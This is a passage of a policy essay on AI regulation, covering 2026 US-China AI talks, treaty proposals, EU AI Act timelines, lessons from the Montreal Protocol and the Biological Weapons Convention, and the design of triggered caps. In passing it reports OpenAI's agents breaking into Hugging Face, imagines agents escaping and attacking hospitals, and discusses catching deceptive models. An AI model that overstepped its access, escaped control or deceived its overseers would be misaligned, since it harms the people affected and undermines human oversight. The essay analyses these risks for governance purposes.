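The co-author replies that a race would be worse. The AI Futures Project expects that, without an agreement, a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Plan A would spread frontier AI among dozens of companies in several countries and let the public see how they train it. The co-author adds that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without the ban on open weights.

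A commenter doubts that the governments in charge would choose the more private version. The commenter argues that any plan that avoids concentrating power has a nearly identical alternative that gives more power to whoever carries it out, and that the participants would do better by choosing the alternative. This is a strong argument for writing privacy and limits on official access into the agreement from the start. It also applies to MIRI's treaty, because a council of two governments would make decisions for everyone else.

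### What the US and China have agreed

Talks between the US and China in 2026 have been about sharing information, not limiting AI. President Trump visited Beijing in May, and President Xi visited Washington for a three-day summit in September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The summit produced no major breakthroughs.

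The two governments' official statements were nearly identical, except that the US preferred the term "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as wanting to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi stressed human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity.

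In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government promised to slow AI development.

The hotline could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese hospitals, for example, a quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the attack for an act of war. But neither government has said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The hotline also relies on each country to report its own accidents, including embarrassing ones.

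Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that American limits on chip sales would continue. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Compliance would be extremely hard to verify, because an outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person approved it.

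At the same summit, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position while the US is ahead, so it is not strong evidence that Beijing would accept inspectors. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

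### What experts expect from the talks

Experts disagree about what the US-China dialogue on AI should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to aim for agreements that constrain Chinese AI and place modest limits on American AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that the dialogue isn't an arms-control negotiation. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks it could instead become a way to manage crises, with red lines that both governments define.

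Carnegie Endowment sees more immediate value in sharing safety tests. It thinks future breakthroughs in testing could come from either the US or China, and that Americans could learn from China's four years of experience registering and testing models, which has not dramatically slowed Chinese innovation. Sharing tests would improve safety at a given level of capability but would not provide more time to control AI. The Center for American Progress thinks efforts to control AI need time most, and that the US and China can help create it.

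Chinese views are also cautiously hopeful. After the May summit, a centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In September, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts could make the relationship more stable.

None of them predicts a verified slowdown soon. Plan A has only a 3% to 15% chance of happening by its writers' individual estimates, according to Friedman, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Friedman would start with much smaller steps: inspections of a few civilian data centres, shared tests for specific catastrophic abilities, and looser export controls in return for compliance. Either country could reverse these steps if the other cheated, so they would require less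 trust than a global deal, but they would also restrict much less at first.

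## Whether gradual tightening arrives in time

The small, reversible steps Friedman proposes would restrict little at first, so most of their value depends on what follows. Governments often start with mild rules and tighten them as a danger becomes clearer. If they do this fast enough with AI, today's light rules could become adequate.

### The case that rules will tighten by default

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, predicted that regulations would "get stricter and become wider in scope" as AI grew more powerful. He wrote soon after President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and thought many stories about AI disaster wrongly assumed an "inattentive humanity".

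Barnett's argument has three premises: people think ahead and often listen to experts; AI improves noticeably over several years, so researchers have time to demonstrate and study its failures; and people naturally care about not being killed. He concluded that if deceptive models turned out to be very hard to catch, evidence of this would build up and regulators would adapt. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to question a model after altering its weights, for example, or check its answers with a separate lie-detecting model.

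Others expected much less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no event after which everyone would agree it was time to act. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined an AI-made virus that killed about 1,000 people and dropped out of the news as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert replied, and Barnett agreed, that harm from a new technology that gets stronger every year would frighten people far more than an oil spill, which they understand.

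Barnett did not think everything would turn out well, and he worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about having none. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even when they copied nothing illegally, and that may have discouraged security research. He also accepted that alignment might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation to solve, though he saw no strong evidence for this.

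### Three years later

Barnett was right about attention, because the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did little damage but was remembered for more than a few days. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the opening week of the UN General Assembly that September. A UN-backed scientific panel cited the hack and warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council.

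Proposed AI rules have grown much stricter, from publishing safety plans to capping research and banning superintelligence, but no law in force limits how capable AI may become or how fast. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires them to publish and follow their own safety plans. Congress has passed no comparable law.

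Barnett's forecast runs to 2035, so he could still be right about the politics, but the rules could come too late anyway. A law on deceptive models that passed in 2034 would come seven years after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to do all AI research.

### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems now start on 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. Those for high-risk systems built into other products start in August 2028.

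Most of those duties have little to do with catastrophic risk, because they cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The duties for general-purpose models are a fairer comparison. The original proposal had no specific rules for such models, and lawmakers added them during negotiations, which is the kind of adaptation Barnett expected. They have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists August 2026 as the start of their enforcement, five years and three months after the proposal.

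The high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat. Parliament nevertheless approved the package containing the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Postponing the duties took eight months from proposal to law, whereas the Act itself took more than three years.

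Smaller legislatures can move faster. California's SB 53 took about a year from its introduction to its entry into force. This table shows the latest date on which lawmakers could have proposed a rule for it to be in force by the time AI does all AI research:

| AI does all AI research by the end of | Latest proposal at SB 53's pace | Latest proposal at the EU's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | End of 2026 | September 2022 |
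| 2029 | End of 2028 | September 2024 |
| 2032 | End of 2031 | September 2027 |

The first row matches the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. For a law to be ready by that date at the EU's pace, work on it would have had to start two months before ChatGPT was released. If the last row is right, even Europe still has a little time. Forecasts have moved by more than four years within one year, so a government can't be sure which row is right.

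Strict rules would probably move more slowly than SB 53 did, because SB 53 requires little of companies. The backers of SB 27 want its cap to start in April 2027, but a California bill that passes in 2027 normally takes effect in January 2028 unless two thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent.

Amodei thinks that the first serious government actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI. He points out that models could hardly program four years ago and now write most of the leading developers' code. He adds that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Waiting for better evidence improves a rule but also delays it, and the delay matters more if AI starts to speed up its own development. If AI advanced ten times faster than it does today, the EU's 16-month postponement would span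 about 13 years of progress at the current rate.

### What a warning can do

Lawmakers can act quickly after an event that frightens or disgusts people. The EU responded to a scandal over the chatbot Grok by banning AI that makes fake nude images of real people, in the same package that postponed its duties for high-risk AI. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026, and it applied from December. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government suspended the country's oldest nuclear reactors for three months, and the suspension turned into a permanent exit from nuclear power.

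A model's capabilities can serve as a warning without an accident. Amodei says Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, made AI's power and risks undeniable, which is partly why he now wants binding rules.

The Grok scandal and Fukushima had visible victims and an obvious remedy, but loss of control may have neither. The most worrying behaviour could happen inside a company, where reporting rules may miss it, as SB 53's rules missed the Hugging Face break-in. A large accident may also come without a small one first. Yudkowsky's position looks too strong after 2026, since several alarms have gone off, but as he expected, they have not produced agreement on what to do.

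### When small steps do nothing

Gradual tightening works best if each step lowers the risk a little, but some measures do almost nothing until they reach a certain strength. In the earlier example of a treaty between the United States and China, a country would gain by cheating unless inspectors had more than a 50% chance of catching it. Raising that chance from 10% to 40% would take a lot of work, and both countries would still have the same incentive to cheat. A further increase to 60% would remove that incentive.

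Similarly, lengthening the tests before a model's release would still leave its internal use unregulated. If the early steps have little visible effect, voters may conclude that regulation doesn't work, when it has not yet gone far enough.

Companies also have more reason to resist rules when the rules start to constrain them. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, and OpenAI opposed even the version that passed until its own agents caused trouble. Frontier developers now ask for regulation more often, but mostly for versions they helped design. Rules that delay their work by a year will also cost them more in 2028 than in 2026 if their revenue keeps growing, so waiting could make strict rules harder to pass.

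### Do weak rules lead to strong ones?

Psychologists have tested something similar on individuals. In "foot-in-the-door" experiments, researchers make a small request, such as signing a petition, and then a larger one, to see whether the small request makes people more likely to agree to the large one. A 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues found mixed evidence, and some experiments found the opposite effect.

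Another meta-analysis, *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a small effect even under the best conditions, with a correlation of 0.17. If half of all participants agreed to the large request, about 58% of those who had heard the small request first would have agreed, compared with 42% of those who had not. The effect appeared only when the request served a socially useful purpose.

We can infer little about legislatures from these experiments. A person who has signed a petition may come to see themselves as a supporter of the cause, but a legislature has hundreds of members, some of whom lose their seats before the next vote, and lobbyists try to sway the rest. Some members may vote for a weak law to avoid a strong one.

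Experiments on climate policy are closer to the political question, and they suggest the opposite. When researchers asked people about a carbon tax alone, 70% supported it. When they also offered a painless alternative, which signed households up for green electricity unless they opted out, support for the tax fell to 55%. Among graduates of a public policy school, many of whom had worked on policy, 76% backed the tax if they heard about it first, and 59% if they heard about the alternative first. But the effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the alternative would achieve. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that politicians who present a disclosure law as the answer to AI risk may be making a stricter law less likely.

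Real climate laws give more support to gradual tightening. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) found a consistent pattern of other climate policies leading up to carbon pricing in the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. This doesn't prove that the earlier policies caused the later ones, because growing public concern could have caused both.

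One plausible cause is that early policies create supporters. *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argues that the first climate policies are in some ways the hardest, because they threaten powerful industries before any strong group exists to defend them. It says early policies should therefore focus on building such groups. A subsidy for solar panels, for instance, creates companies and workers who gain from stricter limits on coal. An earlier post on the blog, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2018), recommends identifying what blocks a stricter policy and choosing early measures that remove it.

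### The treaty that tightened and the one that didn't

The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is probably the best example of a weak agreement that became strong. It grew out of the Vienna Convention of 1985, which required no specific cuts. According to the EPA's *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, the rich countries' commitments on CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, then changed as follows:

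| Year agreed | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Cut consumption by 50% by 1998 |
| 1990 | Phase out completely by 2000 |
| 1992 | Phase out completely by 1996 |

New data had shown that the damage was worse than expected, and the treaty made it easy to respond. Its members can speed up the cuts for any chemical it already covers, and the change applies automatically to every country that has ratified the treaty. The supporting institutions also appeared early. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, expert panels published their first assessments in 1989, the year the treaty took effect. A fund to help poorer countries was operating by 1991, and a procedure for dealing with violations followed in 1992.

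The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further on paper, because it banned a whole class of weapons at once. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the treaty has never had robust verification, and that a decade of efforts to add it collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The treaty's membership has kept growing, to 190 countries in 2025, but SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* reports that procedural deadlock kept that year's meeting from agreeing on anything substantial.

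Members have since tried again. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes a four-year process whose last negotiating session was due in December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. In August, members made progress on a body to track new science but still disagreed about controls on the transfer of materials and technology. Because they decide by consensus, a single country can block any change.

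AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies make the essential input, and inspectors can count it. But CFC makers could sell substitutes. AI is closer to a weapon in this respect, because nobody has a safe product that would replace superintelligence for a country that wants to dominate its rivals. Even the successful phase-out of CFCs was slow by AI's standards, coming in 1996, 22 years after the first scientific warning.

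### The international steps of autumn 2026

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and of shared alerts about serious incidents.

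Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will pursue it while it chairs the G20 in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

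| | Binding? | Limits on AI? | Dates? | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | No | None in common | None | Neither signed |
| UN Secretary-General's call | No | Left to the future framework | A framework by November 2027 | Both are UN members, but Trump rejects global AI rules |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet negotiated | None proposed so far | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Both are in the G20 |

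None of the three would slow anyone down yet. The only firm date is for writing a framework, and countries would then need more time to ratify it, set up inspections and start enforcing it. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so he will not be in office to press for it. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. He welcomed September's calls for pacing but said the situation needed practical solutions. He wants every country to license AI developers, halt recursive self-improvement and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements.

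The Vienna Convention set no specific limits either, and the Montreal Protocol followed only two years later. But the United States, one of the largest makers of CFCs, had joined the convention. The Manchester Compact may have the best chance of repeating this quick tightening, because the G20 includes both countries that matter most. Their membership could also make the compact very weak, since G20 leaders usually act by consensus.

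### After the midterms

In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, though the issue of AI seems to have decided few races.

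President Trump could still veto any law. Supporters would then need two thirds of both houses to override him, or would have to wait for a new president in January 2029, by which time AI may already be doing all AI research. Trump agreed to the White House Accord, so he might accept a law that made its audits compulsory, but he seems much less likely to accept a cap on research.

Congress can do some useful things without him. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas. Committees could ask companies how much of their research AI now does and how they divide their compute. Lawmakers would need to know both before setting a cap. The new majority could also refuse to pass the draft federal law, which would override state rules for three years and could block state caps until 2030.

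### What makes a first step useful

People who favour starting small can reasonably answer the worry about time by saying that strict rules depend on tools and institutions that don't exist yet. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI deliberately. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, signed it and wants people to build those tools "before we need them". Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". A government that capped research compute tomorrow would have few inspectors to enforce the cap, and the EU has already had to delay obligations because its standards were not ready.

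However, a mild rule helps only if it builds the right things. The experience of other laws and treaties suggests asking these questions about it:

- Does it produce facts that a stricter rule would need? Verified reports on how companies use their compute would help a government to set a cap. A published safety framework mostly records what a company has promised.
- Can officials tighten it without starting again? The members of the Montreal Protocol can, and New York's new AI office can add reporting rules without a new law. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention need everyone's consent.
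- Does it set a date or a trigger for the next step? The White House Accord at least has deadlines for hiring auditors and setting internal standards, while the Paris Call has none.
- Does it give anyone a reason to want more? Auditors would gain from wider rules, and so would companies that already comply and want their competitors to do the same.
- Does it leave room for stricter laws? A weak federal law that overrode the states would not.
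- Are its supporters honest about how little it does? If not, voters may think the problem is solved.

Lawmakers could save the most time by passing a strict cap now with a trigger, so that it takes effect only after a defined event, such as AI leading most of a company's research or an agent escaping from a test. Suppose, for illustration, that 24 months remain before AI becomes too dangerous to control, and that warnings serious enough to move lawmakers come once every 18 months on average. If passing and starting a law takes 12 months, a warning has to come in the first 12 months, and the chance of that is about 49%. If the law already exists and takes only three months to start, the warning can come any time in the first 21 months, and the chance rises to 69%.

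But a trigger needs reliable measurements, and companies would have a reason to report results just below it. Lawmakers could also change their minds as the trigger got close. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems had a fixed start date in a law already in force, and lawmakers postponed it six days before it arrived.
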